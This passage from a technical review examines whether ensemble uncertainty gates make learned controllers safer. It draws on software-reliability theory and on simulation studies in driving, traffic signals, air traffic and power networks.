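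Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why independent work leads to failures that coincide. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input x. If two programs are a random sample from that population, the probability that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

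where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the effect with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time instead of 25%.

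This result carries over to ensembles almost unchanged. The population is now all the networks a training program could produce from different random numbers, and θ(x) is the proportion that would be wrong in situation x. With the data, reward and simulator fixed, the members are a random sample from this population, and all N are wrong with probability E[θᴺ]. The earlier example, with a cause that misleads every member, is the extreme case in which θ equals 1 for 5% of situations. In a milder case, each member might be wrong with probability 0.9 in the hard 5% and about 0.058 elsewhere, which again makes 10% overall. All five members would then be wrong in about 3% of cases. Ten members would all be wrong in 1.7% of cases, compared with one in ten billion if their errors were independent.

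Eckhardt and Lee's figures are for majority voting, so they do not carry over to gates. In one hypothetical case, programs had an average failure probability of 0.0002, and the system built from them had to fail less than once in a billion runs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but allowing for hard inputs raised the number to seventeen. Gating is easier than voting because the score can rise when one member disagrees strongly or when members are wrong in different directions. But if only one of five members disagrees, and only mildly, the score may stay below the threshold.

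Two further results from this literature suggest that the problem is hard to remove. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Training an ensemble longer on one simulator could have the same effect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

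### A simple second channel

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argue in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the failure rates of a safety system's two channels cannot generally be multiplied. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both may fail together on more than one in a million, because, as Eckhardt and Lee had argued, a demand that defeats one channel is probably a hard one. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication is valid, however, if the second channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all.

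Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could cause a critical failure. Then

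P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A · p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied because p_B is the chance that the simple channel has any fault at all, which does not depend on the demand. A hard demand makes a faulty channel more likely to fail, but it cannot create a fault. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. If p_A were 0.001 and assessors put the chance of imperfection at 1%, the system would fail on at most one demand in 100,000. However, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be related. Littlewood and Povyakalo address this problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*.

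This bound does not help an ensemble, because none of its neural networks is simple enough to support a claim of perfection. Adding a simple fallback controller does not help either if it depends on the gate. Each Sizewell channel can shut down the reactor by itself, but a fallback controller acts only after the uncertainty score crosses its threshold, so it does not act when the score is wrongly low. The bound is better suited to a safety guard, such as a simple circuit that forces a traffic signal to flashing red when conflicting movements both have green. Such a circuit could plausibly be free of faults, and it works independently of the policy and the ensemble. The bound would then cover conflicting greens, but not a legal green that was a poor choice.

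Channels that share sensors can also fail together. Littlewood and Rushby cite an October 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. It was caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the data on the wing's angle to the airflow, and that software had no differently designed backup. Similarly, a traffic policy, its ensemble and its fallback controller may all depend on the same faulty detector.

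Diversity can still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby note that the diverse software in Airbus flight controls had apparently had no critical failure in a vast amount of service. They also describe how nuclear engineers make protection channels differ by basing them on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Knight and Leveson doubted that chance would produce enough diversity between programs, and an ensemble that varies only its random numbers relies on chance. A developer could instead train the members on different simulators or on data from different detectors, and then test how often they make the same mistakes.

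### Novelty and danger

Even an ensemble with independent errors would measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. Road closures for a city marathon may give an intersection a traffic pattern that never occurred in training. If there are hardly any cars, almost any signal sequence will work, and a handover achieves nothing.

The opposite case, in which the members agree on a harmful policy, is worse. Suppose the reward counts only vehicle delay, and the policy learns to make pedestrians wait several minutes until some cross on red. This happens on ordinary weekdays, which make up most of the training data. The members agree because they all estimate vehicle delay accurately, and more training would make them agree more closely. A simulator error, such as the lorries that brake like cars, can have the same effect.

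Early work such as *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Selby and Staley, 2022) defined all states outside the training distribution as unsafe. The paper's score was meant to determine when another decision-making process should replace a learned policy. The method used two networks. The first had fixed random weights and converted each state into numbers, and the second learned to reproduce those numbers for the states that occurred in training. The second network makes larger errors in unfamiliar states, so the method tracked its average error over time and switched off the policy when that average no longer matched the values from training.

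The test policy had learned the video game Breakout on a black background. The standard score responded only to large changes in the background. With a sine function added to the fixed network to make it more sensitive, the method signalled a switch at step 50 on a very dark grey background. It had successfully detected novelty, but the ball, paddle and bricks still followed the same rules, so a handover would be useful only if the policy played badly on grey.

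### Gates on risk, uncertainty or both

A direct way to separate novelty from danger is to estimate both and compare gates that use one or the other. Shithil and Liu (2026) did this in *SEVI* with robot arms learning by trial and error. In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it, or carry a nut to a peg. A real arm had to plug a USB connector into a slot without using excessive force or touching protected areas of the motherboard.

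Before each action, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation, and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. Instead of an ensemble, it uses evidential learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over its answer. These parameters indicate how much evidence supports the answer. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on human demonstrations and set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

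They counted unsafe events throughout training, with averages over five runs in simulation and three three-hour sessions on the real arm:

| Method | Blocks (simulated) | Nut (simulated) | USB (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery when risk is high | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Recovery when risk or uncertainty is high | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The combined gate also produced better final policies, raising success on the USB task from 66% with the risk-only gate to 83%. Across the three tasks, it had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than the risk-only gate and 31.1% fewer than the uncertainty-only gate. Based on these percentages, there were about 626 events with risk alone and 695 with uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone was therefore the weaker signal, but it added information that the risk estimate lacked.

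It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from that information. With the same thresholds and proposed actions, the combined gate hands over at least as often as the risk-only gate, because it triggers whenever either estimate is high. Shithil and Liu did not equalise the handover rates or compare against random handovers, so more frequent use of the recovery policy may explain part of the gain. Their policies were also still exploring, so they would have proposed unfamiliar actions more often than a finished controller. Training the critic required examples of failure, and a road or grid operator cannot cause accidents to collect them.

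### Benchmarks of the uncertainty signal

Other tests omit the fallback controller and measure only how well a score detects a change in conditions, usually by the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a period with a fault is higher than one from a normal period. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

This measure can mislead if scores drift during normal operation. A score that rises every day towards the evening peak will appear to detect any incident that starts at five o'clock. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore ran each test twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without, and compared scores from the same time step. The policy in the benchmark lands a simulated spacecraft, and the nine kinds of fault include noisy sensors, delayed observations and stuck engines.

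In a later, larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten policies in each. The main results cover the four faults that they could apply consistently in all six: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find faults in normal runs when judged without the time-matched comparison.

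| Detector | Average AUROC, one environment and nine faults | Average AUROC, six environments and four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Prediction error of one network | not tested | 0.911 |
| Smallest prediction error in a probabilistic ensemble | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| ACTI, the method proposed in the larger study | not tested | 0.958 |

In the larger study, a single network's prediction error detected faults better than an ensemble's disagreement, because prediction error compares the predicted next state with the actual outcome, while disagreement only compares the members' predictions with one another. When a blockage further down the road has not yet changed the vehicle counts at an intersection, the members may all predict that a green light will clear the queue, so their disagreement stays low. The prediction error rises as soon as the queue fails to clear.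 This warning comes only after the action, which may be soon enough for a traffic queue but too late for an overloaded power line.

ACTI compares how well two networks predict each transition, one forwards and one backwards in time. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version with only the forward network, which had a similar AUROC and raised the alarm sooner. Much of the improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps; the plain ensemble score was not averaged. For a traffic signal that makes a decision every five seconds, 20 steps would be 100 seconds.

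A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, ACTI also flagged 12.8% of the normal ones. At the same rate, the traffic signal would hand over about 2,200 of its 17,280 daily decisions unnecessarily. Some faults were hard for every method to detect. In the first benchmark, the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.697 for delayed observations, which look normal because they were correct a few steps earlier. For a fault that altered the spacecraft's motion only when it fired its main engine, the best AUROC was 0.636.

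These benchmarks measure how well a method detects faults, not how well it detects danger. For three of the four faults in the main comparison, Mittag and colleagues recorded a normal run and altered the sensor readings afterwards. The policy never acted on the altered readings, so they could not cause harm. The disagreement figures are also only indirect evidence about many gates, because the ensemble predicted future states, whereas those gates compare estimates of an action's value.

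### Ensembles against a single network

Defenders of ensembles can accept all this and reply that the realistic alternative is a single network's own confidence, which is worse. Shithil and Liu's study allows a partial test, because they also trained an ordinary single safety critic and an ensemble of critics to predict which runs would be unsafe. Averaging the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs correctly passed, the ensemble beat the single critic in all six comparisons, three in familiar conditions and three in altered ones. The results in altered conditions, which matter most for a gate, were:

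| Task | Measure | Single critic | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Unsafe runs caught | 61% | 63% | 73% |
| Blocks | Safe runs passed | 71% | 85% | 88% |
| Nut | Unsafe runs caught | 38% | 34% | 48% |
| Nut | Safe runs passed | 59% | 85% | 83% |
| USB | Unsafe runs caught | 51% | 43% | 57% |
| USB | Safe runs passed | 65% | 85% | 91% |

The ensemble did better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught slightly more unsafe runs than the single critic on the block task and fewer on the other two. It missed 57% of the unsafe USB runs, and even SEVI missed 43%. The ensemble also raised its alarms later in the run than the single critic on both tasks where Shithil and Liu measured detection time.

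Lowering the ensemble's threshold would catch more unsafe runs but reduce its advantage on safe ones. The table gives only one setting for each method, so it does not show which would do better at the same false-alarm rate. The reply is correct about overall accuracy, but this evidence does not support the stronger claim that an ensemble misses fewer hazards.

Another proposal is to train the gate on an ensemble's past mistakes. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE* (2026), tried this on twelve sets of medical images, where the gate decides which images to refer to a doctor. They used labelled examples to train a small network to recognise when the ensemble was likely to be wrong. The error score, which combines the error rate with the share of images accepted, was on average 68.2% lower than with a standard ensemble and a fixed threshold. A similar gate for a controller would need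 a record of situations in which the policy had acted badly.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold can miss cases in which all the members are confidently wrong. Their own gate cannot completely solve this problem, because its only inputs are the highest probability in the ensemble's average prediction and the entropy of that prediction, which measures how widely it spreads over the possible answers. When every member is certain of the same answer, both inputs are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. To tell the two cases apart, a gate needs information from outside the ensemble, such as a reading from a different sensor or the observed result of the last action.

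## Simulation studies in road traffic and air traffic

Researchers can replay the same traffic in a driving simulator with and without an uncertainty gate, then count the collisions the gate prevents and measure the delay it adds. Carl-Johan Hoel and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and the Volvo Group developed gates for simulated vehicles in three studies in 2020 and 2021, and researchers were still building on their method in 2026.

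### Three driving studies

Each of the three studies trained an ensemble of ten networks with prior functions and compared it with an ordinary policy trained on the same traffic.

| | Highway, April 2020 | Intersections, June 2020 | Intersections, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive a truck along a three-lane, one-way highway | Cross a road with traffic from one or both directions | Drive a truck across a road with obstructed views |
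| Desired speeds of other vehicles in training | 15–35 m/s | 8–12 m/s | 10–15 m/s |
| Changed conditions | A stopped, speeding or oncoming vehicle | Other vehicles at a single set speed, up to 20 m/s | Top speed of other vehicles raised to as much as 25 m/s |
| Uncertainty measure | Coefficient of variation of the value estimates | Coefficient of variation of the value estimates | Variance across members and across quantiles |
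| Fallback action | Brake at 4 m/s² in the same lane | Give way, with stronger braking than the policy can use | Stop before the intersection, if still possible |
| Test episodes in familiar traffic | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The highway study provides the weakest evidence for the gate. Hoel and colleagues switched the gate off for the tests in familiar traffic, where the trained ensemble policy completed all test episodes without a collision and earned a higher reward than the simulator's built-in driver model. These results therefore do not show how often the gate would have braked needlessly. Hoel and colleagues used the gate only in individual staged scenes, which give no collision rate.

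The fallback action could also easily prevent a collision in the best-known of these scenes, in which the truck approaches a stopped vehicle at 25 m/s. The truck detects the vehicle from 200 metres away and, braking at 4 m/s², can stop in about 78 metres. The scene therefore tests whether the uncertainty score rises in time, but not whether a gate still helps when the fallback controller might also fail.

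In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) ran the gate in familiar traffic as well. Their simulated vehicle crosses a road with up to four other vehicles on it. A quarter of these stop at the intersection, and the rest drive through regardless of what the controlled vehicle does. Four times a second, the policy chooses whether to go, give way or follow one of the others. In familiar traffic, the coefficient of variation settled at about 0.04, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

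Without the gate, the trained policy had occasional collisions in the 100 familiar test episodes. In one collision, it braked too late, and its uncertainty rose sharply beforehand. With the gate on, it had no collisions. Hoel and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble members' continued disagreement about situations that were rare in training. The result is encouraging, but 100 episodes are too few to establish a low collision rate. If the true rate were 3%, 100 episodes would still have no collisions about 5% of the time.

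Hoel and colleagues then gave all the other vehicles the same speed and repeated the test at speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. The share of episodes with at least one handover rose with the speed, as it should. They plotted the collision rates but did not give the numerical values, and they say in one place that the gate prevented "most" collisions and in another "almost all". They gave no figures for the time lost or for crossings that the vehicle failed to complete within the 20-second limit.

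The comparison also favoured the gate because the fallback action could brake at up to 10 m/s², while the policy was limited to 5 m/s² and had to change its acceleration gradually for comfort. From 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop at the lower rate and 5 metres at the higher one. Some of the prevented collisions may therefore be due to harder braking. A fairer baseline would have let the ungated policy brake just as hard. The higher rate is also about the most an ordinary car can achieve on dry asphalt, so the fallback action would be less effective in rain.

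### What the gate added, and what it cost

The 2021 study has the most complete figures. They make it possible to separate the benefit of the gate from the benefit of training a better policy:

| Arrangement, in familiar dense traffic | Collisions (% of episodes) | Mean crossing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 4.0 | 31.7 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, no gate | 1.5 | 38.0 |
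| Ensemble of quantile networks, no gate | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| Ensemble of quantile networks, limits on both kinds of uncertainty | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Replacing the ordinary policy with the ensemble of quantile networks produced more than three quarters of the reduction in collisions and took almost no extra time. The gate removed the remaining 0.9 percentage points but lengthened the average crossing by about 17 seconds, an increase of more than half. In a comparison of only the ordinary policy and the complete gated system, both improvements would appear to come from the gate.

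Hoel and colleagues also compared the gate with cautious training, in which a policy learns to maximise the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst half or tenth, instead of all outcomes. Training on the worst half reduced collisions to 0.6%, with a crossing time of 37.0 seconds. A gate on aleatoric uncertainty did slightly better, with collisions at 0.5% and a crossing time of 34.7 seconds. At a collision rate of 0.2%, crossing took 39.2 seconds with the gate and 45.0 with cautious training. Cautious training also requires a new policy for each level of caution, but it is useful where no safe fallback action exists.

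A second scenario, with sparse traffic, shows that a policy can be dangerous even when it predicts the risk correctly. Buildings or other obstacles hide the crossing road until the truck is close. Both the ordinary policy and a quantile network trained on average outcomes learned to drive past at full speed, and they collided in about 11% of episodes. The quantile network correctly predicted a small chance of a collision, but the penalty for a collision was 10 points and the reward for a successful crossing was also 10, so crossing fast gave a higher average reward despite occasional crashes. A policy trained on the worst half of its outcomes slowed down instead. It collided in 0.1% of episodes, and its average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. More data would not have corrected the faster policy, and an epistemic gate would not have been triggered, because the fault lay in what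 the training rewarded.

For the test in unfamiliar traffic, the truck started near the intersection with a clear view, and the top speed of the crossing cars rose in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. Without a gate, collisions increased significantly. A strict limit on epistemic uncertainty kept them close to zero, but more episodes timed out because the truck had not crossed within 100 seconds. The gate therefore prevented collisions partly by keeping the truck from crossing. Its backup policy can stop the truck safely but can't get it across, so if every car is faster than those in training, the truck may wait until the traffic changes. Hoel and colleagues give the collision and timeout results only as graphs.

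In both intersection studies, all the other traffic is on the crossing road, and no vehicle follows the one under control. A sudden stop therefore cannot cause a rear-end collision, and a long wait does not hold up a queue. The simulations leave out these two effects, which are among the main dangers of stopping on a real road.

### Uncertainty as a request for help

More recent work has used similar estimates mainly to improve training. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the driving simulator CARLA to control a car's speed at intersections without traffic lights. The policy receives a camera image, a map from a laser scanner and the car's speed and acceleration. Their ensemble is a single network with several output branches, each trained on a different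 subset of the data.

During training, an expert takes over whenever epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds its threshold. The expert is CARLA's rule-based driving program, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle. Each threshold is a percentile of recent uncertainty values, so it falls as the policy improves. In the best version, the expert drives for five steps and is unavailable for the next five, and advice is available for half of the training steps. The policy learns from the expert's actions as well as its own.

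Abouelazm and colleagues tested the policies at three intersections that were absent from training, with traffic at 75% and 100% of the simulator's capacity. Every policy drove without the expert:

| Arrangement | Success rate, 75% traffic | Success rate, 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice in training | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time, for half of training | 73.5% | 60.7% |
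| Five steps at a time, for three quarters of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Best training method, plus an uncertainty gate in operation | 76.1% | 67.2% |

Advice triggered by uncertainty did not help when it lasted only one step, but it did when the expert drove for longer, perhaps because the policy then saw complete manoeuvres. The experiments did not include a version where the expert drove for five steps at random times, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from timing the advice by uncertainty. Too much advice made the policy worse than one trained without any.

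Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a rule for ending the expert's turn early, which could be relevant to any gate that has to return control. At each step, it estimates the probability that the policy's action is better than the expert's:

P = Φ( (μ_p − μ_e) / √(σ_p² + σ_e²) )

Here μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the branches' estimates for the policy's action, μ_e and σ_e are those for the expert's action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimates count only the worse outcomes of each action. If the policy's action has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and the expert's has 5 and 4, the probability P is about 58%. Control returns to the policy when P exceeds a required level, which falls the longer the expert drives. With advice available for three quarters of training, this rule raised the success rate in the lighter traffic from 64.2% to 72.1%.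 With advice for half of training, it reduced the rate from 73.5% to 71.4%. Using the rule to return control in operation has a weakness, because the rule depends on the same ensemble whose uncertainty caused the handover.

The last row of the table comes from a separate test in operation, in which the car brakes to a stop when the aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of its values on a validation set. Abouelazm and colleagues call this uncertainty gate a safety guard. In conditions like those of the validation set, it would trigger at about one decision in ten. The gain of 2.6 percentage points in the lighter traffic is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was nearly five points. The gain of 6.5 points in the heavier traffic is clearer.

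The study uses both kinds of uncertainty in training but only aleatoric uncertainty in operation, so an unfamiliar situation does not in itself make the car stop. The results also combine collisions, driving off the road and timeouts into one failure rate, so readers cannot tell how many collisions the gate prevented. With the gate on, that rate was still 32.8% in the heavier traffic.

### Voting and transfer in traffic-signal control

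A car can stop when the uncertainty score is high, but a traffic signal has to keep serving every road, so its natural fallback is an ordinary signal program. Two studies of learned signal controllers use ensembles or uncertainty estimates, but neither has the controller switch to such a program during operation.

*Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents RELight, a controller that uses an ensemble of ten networks to improve learning. Every five seconds, the networks vote on whether to keep or change the lights at a simulated intersection. A common error in training is to learn from the highest of several noisy value estimates, which tends to be too high by chance. RELight counteracts this bias by learning from the lowest estimate among four randomly chosen networks. It also reuses its data heavily, with a ratio of 40 between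 the data used for learning and the data collected.

In a test on an hour of traffic recorded by cameras at an intersection in Hangzhou, China, RELight kept the average queue to 2.7 vehicles, compared with 8.4 for IntelliLight, an earlier learned controller, and 19.5 for a fixed signal plan. But RELight did slightly worse than the fixed plan on the study's measure of delay, at 3.61 against 3.38. The controller learned while it ran, so the study had no separate test in unfamiliar conditions.

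RELight's controller does not use the margin of the vote, so a vote of ten to none has the same effect on the lights as a vote of six to four. A gate could switch the lights to a fixed plan whenever fewer than, say, eight networks agree, but Qi and colleagues did not test one. The votes might also be a poor measure of uncertainty. The ten networks, unlike those in the driving studies' ensembles, all learn from the same records and towards the same target value, which tends to make them agree.

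Another study uses uncertainty to transfer a policy from one environment to another. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, started from the problem that real vehicles accelerate and brake differently from simulated ones. Their method, UGAT, changes the policy's actions in the simulator so that they have the same effects as on the real street. It has two models:

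- A forward model, trained on data from the street, predicts the traffic that will follow the policy's chosen action.
- An inverse model, trained on data from the simulator, finds the action that would produce that traffic in the simulator.

Suppose the policy gives green to the northern road during snow. The forward model predicts that the queue will barely shrink, because vehicles start slowly. The inverse model then selects an action that leaves the simulated queue almost unchanged, which may be to give green to a different road. The simulator carries out that action, and the policy learns that a green light does little to shorten the queue in snow.

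This can make training worse if the models were trained on too little data about a situation to find the right action. UGAT therefore estimates the uncertainty of each replacement action. If the uncertainty is at or above a threshold, the simulator carries out the policy's original action. UGAT uses this check only in simulation, so the finished policy runs without an uncertainty gate.

Da and colleagues did not use a real street. They trained the policy in one simulator, CityFlow, and used another, SUMO, as the "real world", with vehicle settings to represent loaded trucks, rain or snow. In CityFlow, the average journey took 111 seconds. In SUMO with lightly loaded trucks, a policy transferred without adjustment took 159 seconds, a gap of about 48. The gap depended on how UGAT used uncertainty:

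| Training method | Gap in average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No replacement actions | 47.7 |
| Every action replaced | 44.9 |
| Replaced if uncertainty is below 0.2 | 68.6 |
| Replaced if uncertainty is below 0.5 | 39.1 |
| Replaced if uncertainty is below 0.8 | 48.5 |
| Replaced if uncertainty is below its recent average | 33.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the uncertainty estimate, since replacing every action reduced the gap by only about three seconds. But with the wrong fixed threshold, the policy performed considerably worse than it did with no adjustment. The best results came from a threshold that followed the average uncertainty during training. This rule would be unsafe for a gate in operation, because a long period of unfamiliar traffic would raise the average and make the gate more permissive.

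Across the four settings, UGAT reduced the gap by between 19% and 30%. In snow, the average journey fell from 332 to 284 seconds, which is still more than two and a half times the figure in CityFlow. These gains required data from the conditions the policy would face. Da and colleagues collected this data in SUMO during training, and they suggest that existing traffic logs from the street could be used instead. The method therefore adapts a policy to a known difference between simulator and street, but it would not train the policy for a sudden snowfall that is missing from the data.

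### Robust signal control without a gate

Other researchers have tried to make the policy itself less sensitive to change. In 2019, Rodrigues and Azevedo designed a signal controller to tolerate failed detectors. For each green phase, it observes only the longest queue among the lanes that share the phase, instead of one reading per lane. If the detector in one lane fails and reports zero, a queue in another of those lanes can still trigger a green light. The observation also includes the time since each phase was last green, which does not depend on detectors and helps prevent the controller from neglecting a road.

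This design does not protect against a detector that wrongly reports a long queue, because taking the maximum passes the false reading to the policy. It also does not help on a road with only one lane per phase.

Rodrigues and Azevedo found that dropout was another key part of their method. It spreads the network's decisions over several inputs, so a wrong reading from one detector matters less. They used it only in training, to make the policy more stable, and it provides no uncertainty estimate. The controller does not signal that a detector has failed, so its operators would need a separate system to detect failures.

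Training on more varied traffic is a simpler approach. Kwesiga and colleagues (2026) compared learned policies with optimised actuated control. The learned controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement. The policy trained on a single demand pattern performed worse on unseen patterns, but the policy trained on several still outperformed actuated control, even on patterns very different from those it was trained on.

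A gate that hands the intersection to actuated control whenever traffic is unfamiliar would have increased delays here, because the policy still outperformed actuated control on the new patterns. A gate could be useful for the narrowly trained policy, but only on patterns where that policy performs worse than actuated control.

The study is limited by its hypothetical intersection, which has no right turns and uses default settings for driver behaviour. Kwesiga and colleagues also assume that connected vehicles or video cameras will supply the vehicle counts. Training on varied demand does not prepare a policy for failed sensors or blocked roads, so a gate might still help in those cases.

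### Speed advice for aircraft

A comparable task in air traffic is separation assurance, or keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, added a safety module to a learned policy that advises aircraft to change speed. One part uses Monte Carlo dropout to account for uncertainty in the policy, and the other adds disturbances to the policy's observations to account for uncertainty about the state of the traffic. Both parts made the policy significantly safer in an open-source air traffic simulator.

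Unlike UGAT, this module works during operation, but it improves the policy's own advice rather than handing over to a conventional system. The objection to Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of missing knowledge also applies here. The module may work mainly by averaging out errors in individual decisions, which would be useful but would not warn a human air traffic controller that the situation was unfamiliar.

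The system in *A Deep Ensemble Method for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to switching between controllers. It adjusts aircraft speeds to avoid conflicts and congestion and to improve punctuality. One of its two policies uses local information and compares the current situation with stored examples, while the other is a deep neural network with a wider view. Another learned component chooses which policy to follow. In a simulator from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the combination outperformed three existing methods on data covering thousands of aircraft.

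"Ensemble" means something different here than in the driving studies. Ghosh and colleagues' system learns which of two dissimilar policies does better in which situation. Because both policies and the choice between them are learned, all three may fail in traffic unlike anything in the training data. A conventional fallback controller would not share that weakness, although it might have others.

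### The limits of simulated test shifts

The researchers chose the unfamiliar conditions in these studies, and mostly chose changes that are easy to see in the policy's observations. In the highway study, for example, the network receives the speed of each nearby vehicle relative to the truck, divided by 20 metres per second. When the truck travels at its top speed of 25 metres per second, the cars' desired speeds in training correspond to inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The stopped vehicle gives −1.25, and the car at 55 metres per second gives 1.5. A range check on that input would have detected both without an ensemble.

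None of the three driving studies compared the ensemble with such a range check. The comparison would have been informative, because an ensemble is most useful for unusual combinations of ordinary inputs. All three studies gave the policy the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles it could observe. In the 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues list sensor noise as future work. A sensor fault that produces plausible but wrong values would be a much harder test than a speeding car.

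A test condition also no longer shows how a gate handles unfamiliar situations once developers have used it to choose settings. In the 2021 study, the ensemble's settings mattered mainly when cars drove faster than in training, so a developer who picks the settings that perform best at 25 metres per second has tuned the gate to speeding cars. The developer then needs to test the gate on something else, such as a vehicle that reverses or a cyclist who crosses on red.

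The collision rate in real traffic depends partly on how often a shift occurs, so even a perfect result on a chosen shift does not establish that rate. Suppose that one crossing in 200 involves a car faster than any in training, that the ungated policy collides in 20% of those cases, and that the gate prevents all of these collisions. The gate prevents one collision per 1,000 crossings. If such cars appear at only one crossing in 20,000, it prevents one per 100,000, but adds the same waiting time in ordinary traffic. A simulation in which every test episode contains a speeding car cannot estimate how often such cars appear.

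The policies are also trained and tested in the same simulator. In the 2021 study, the crossing cars follow the same driver model in training and testing, and only their top speed changes. If the model is wrong about how drivers behave at intersections, the policy learns the error and still passes the test, which contains the same error. An unrealistic driver model can also make results look worse than they should, as in Hoel and colleagues' study, where the simulated cars do not react to the truck. In Abouelazm and colleagues' study, even the expert came from the simulator. The test intersections were new to the policy, but the vehicles and sensors came from the same software.

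Testing in a second simulator removes part of this problem. The policy in the UGAT study performed much worse in SUMO than in CityFlow, and a test in CityFlow alone would not have shown this. However, Da and colleagues also chose the settings for trucks, rain and snow, and they trained UGAT on data from the same simulator they tested it in. A stricter test would collect that data in simulated rain and then run the policy in simulated snow. The result would still depend on how well SUMO's snow settings match real conditions, which only measurements on snowy streets can establish.

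## Simulation studies in power networks, buildings and communications

An electricity network, like a traffic signal, has to keep working when its learned policy is uncertain, so the fallback controller must be able to run it without the policy. Zhang tested such an arrangement in simulations published in September 2026. His main test case is a European low-voltage network with 907 connection points, or buses. He added solar panels, generators, 13 batteries, and ten banks of capacitors, which help to hold voltages steady. The policy chooses 286 settings for the network once an hour.

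### Disagreement about whole distributions

Zhang's ensemble consists of quantile networks, as in the 2021 truck study, and has six members in the standard version. Each member makes several predictions by Monte Carlo dropout, and every prediction is a full distribution of returns. The epistemic score is the mean squared distance between these distributions and their average:

U = (1/B) · Σ ∫ [q_b(τ) − q̄(τ)]² dτ

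Here B is the number of distributions, q_b(τ) is the return at quantile τ in distribution b, and q̄(τ) is the average of q_b(τ) over all B distributions. The sum runs over the distributions, and the integral runs over τ from 0 to 1.

Suppose that one member predicts returns of 9, 10 and 11 at three quantiles, and another predicts 4, 10 and 16. Both have a mean of 10, so the truck study's epistemic variance, which compares only the means, would be zero. Zhang's score, which compares each prediction with the average at its quantile (6.5, 10 or 13.5), would be about 4.2. It can therefore be high when the members agree about the average outcome but not about the worst one, which is useful in a network where overloads are rare.

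During training, Zhang rewards the ensemble members for differing in their mean predictions, to stop them from becoming identical. The reward also applies to situations in the training data, so some of the disagreement in familiar conditions comes from the training method rather than from missing knowledge.

During training, the controller also favours actions on which the members disagree, so it explores unfamiliar conditions. The resulting policy achieved a higher final reward than six other learning methods and the lowest constraint cost, the penalty for voltages outside their limits and overloaded equipment. Zhang credits part of this advantage to the exploration. As in the driving studies, some of the ensemble's benefit therefore comes from a better policy and would remain without a gate.

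### Setting the threshold from known failures

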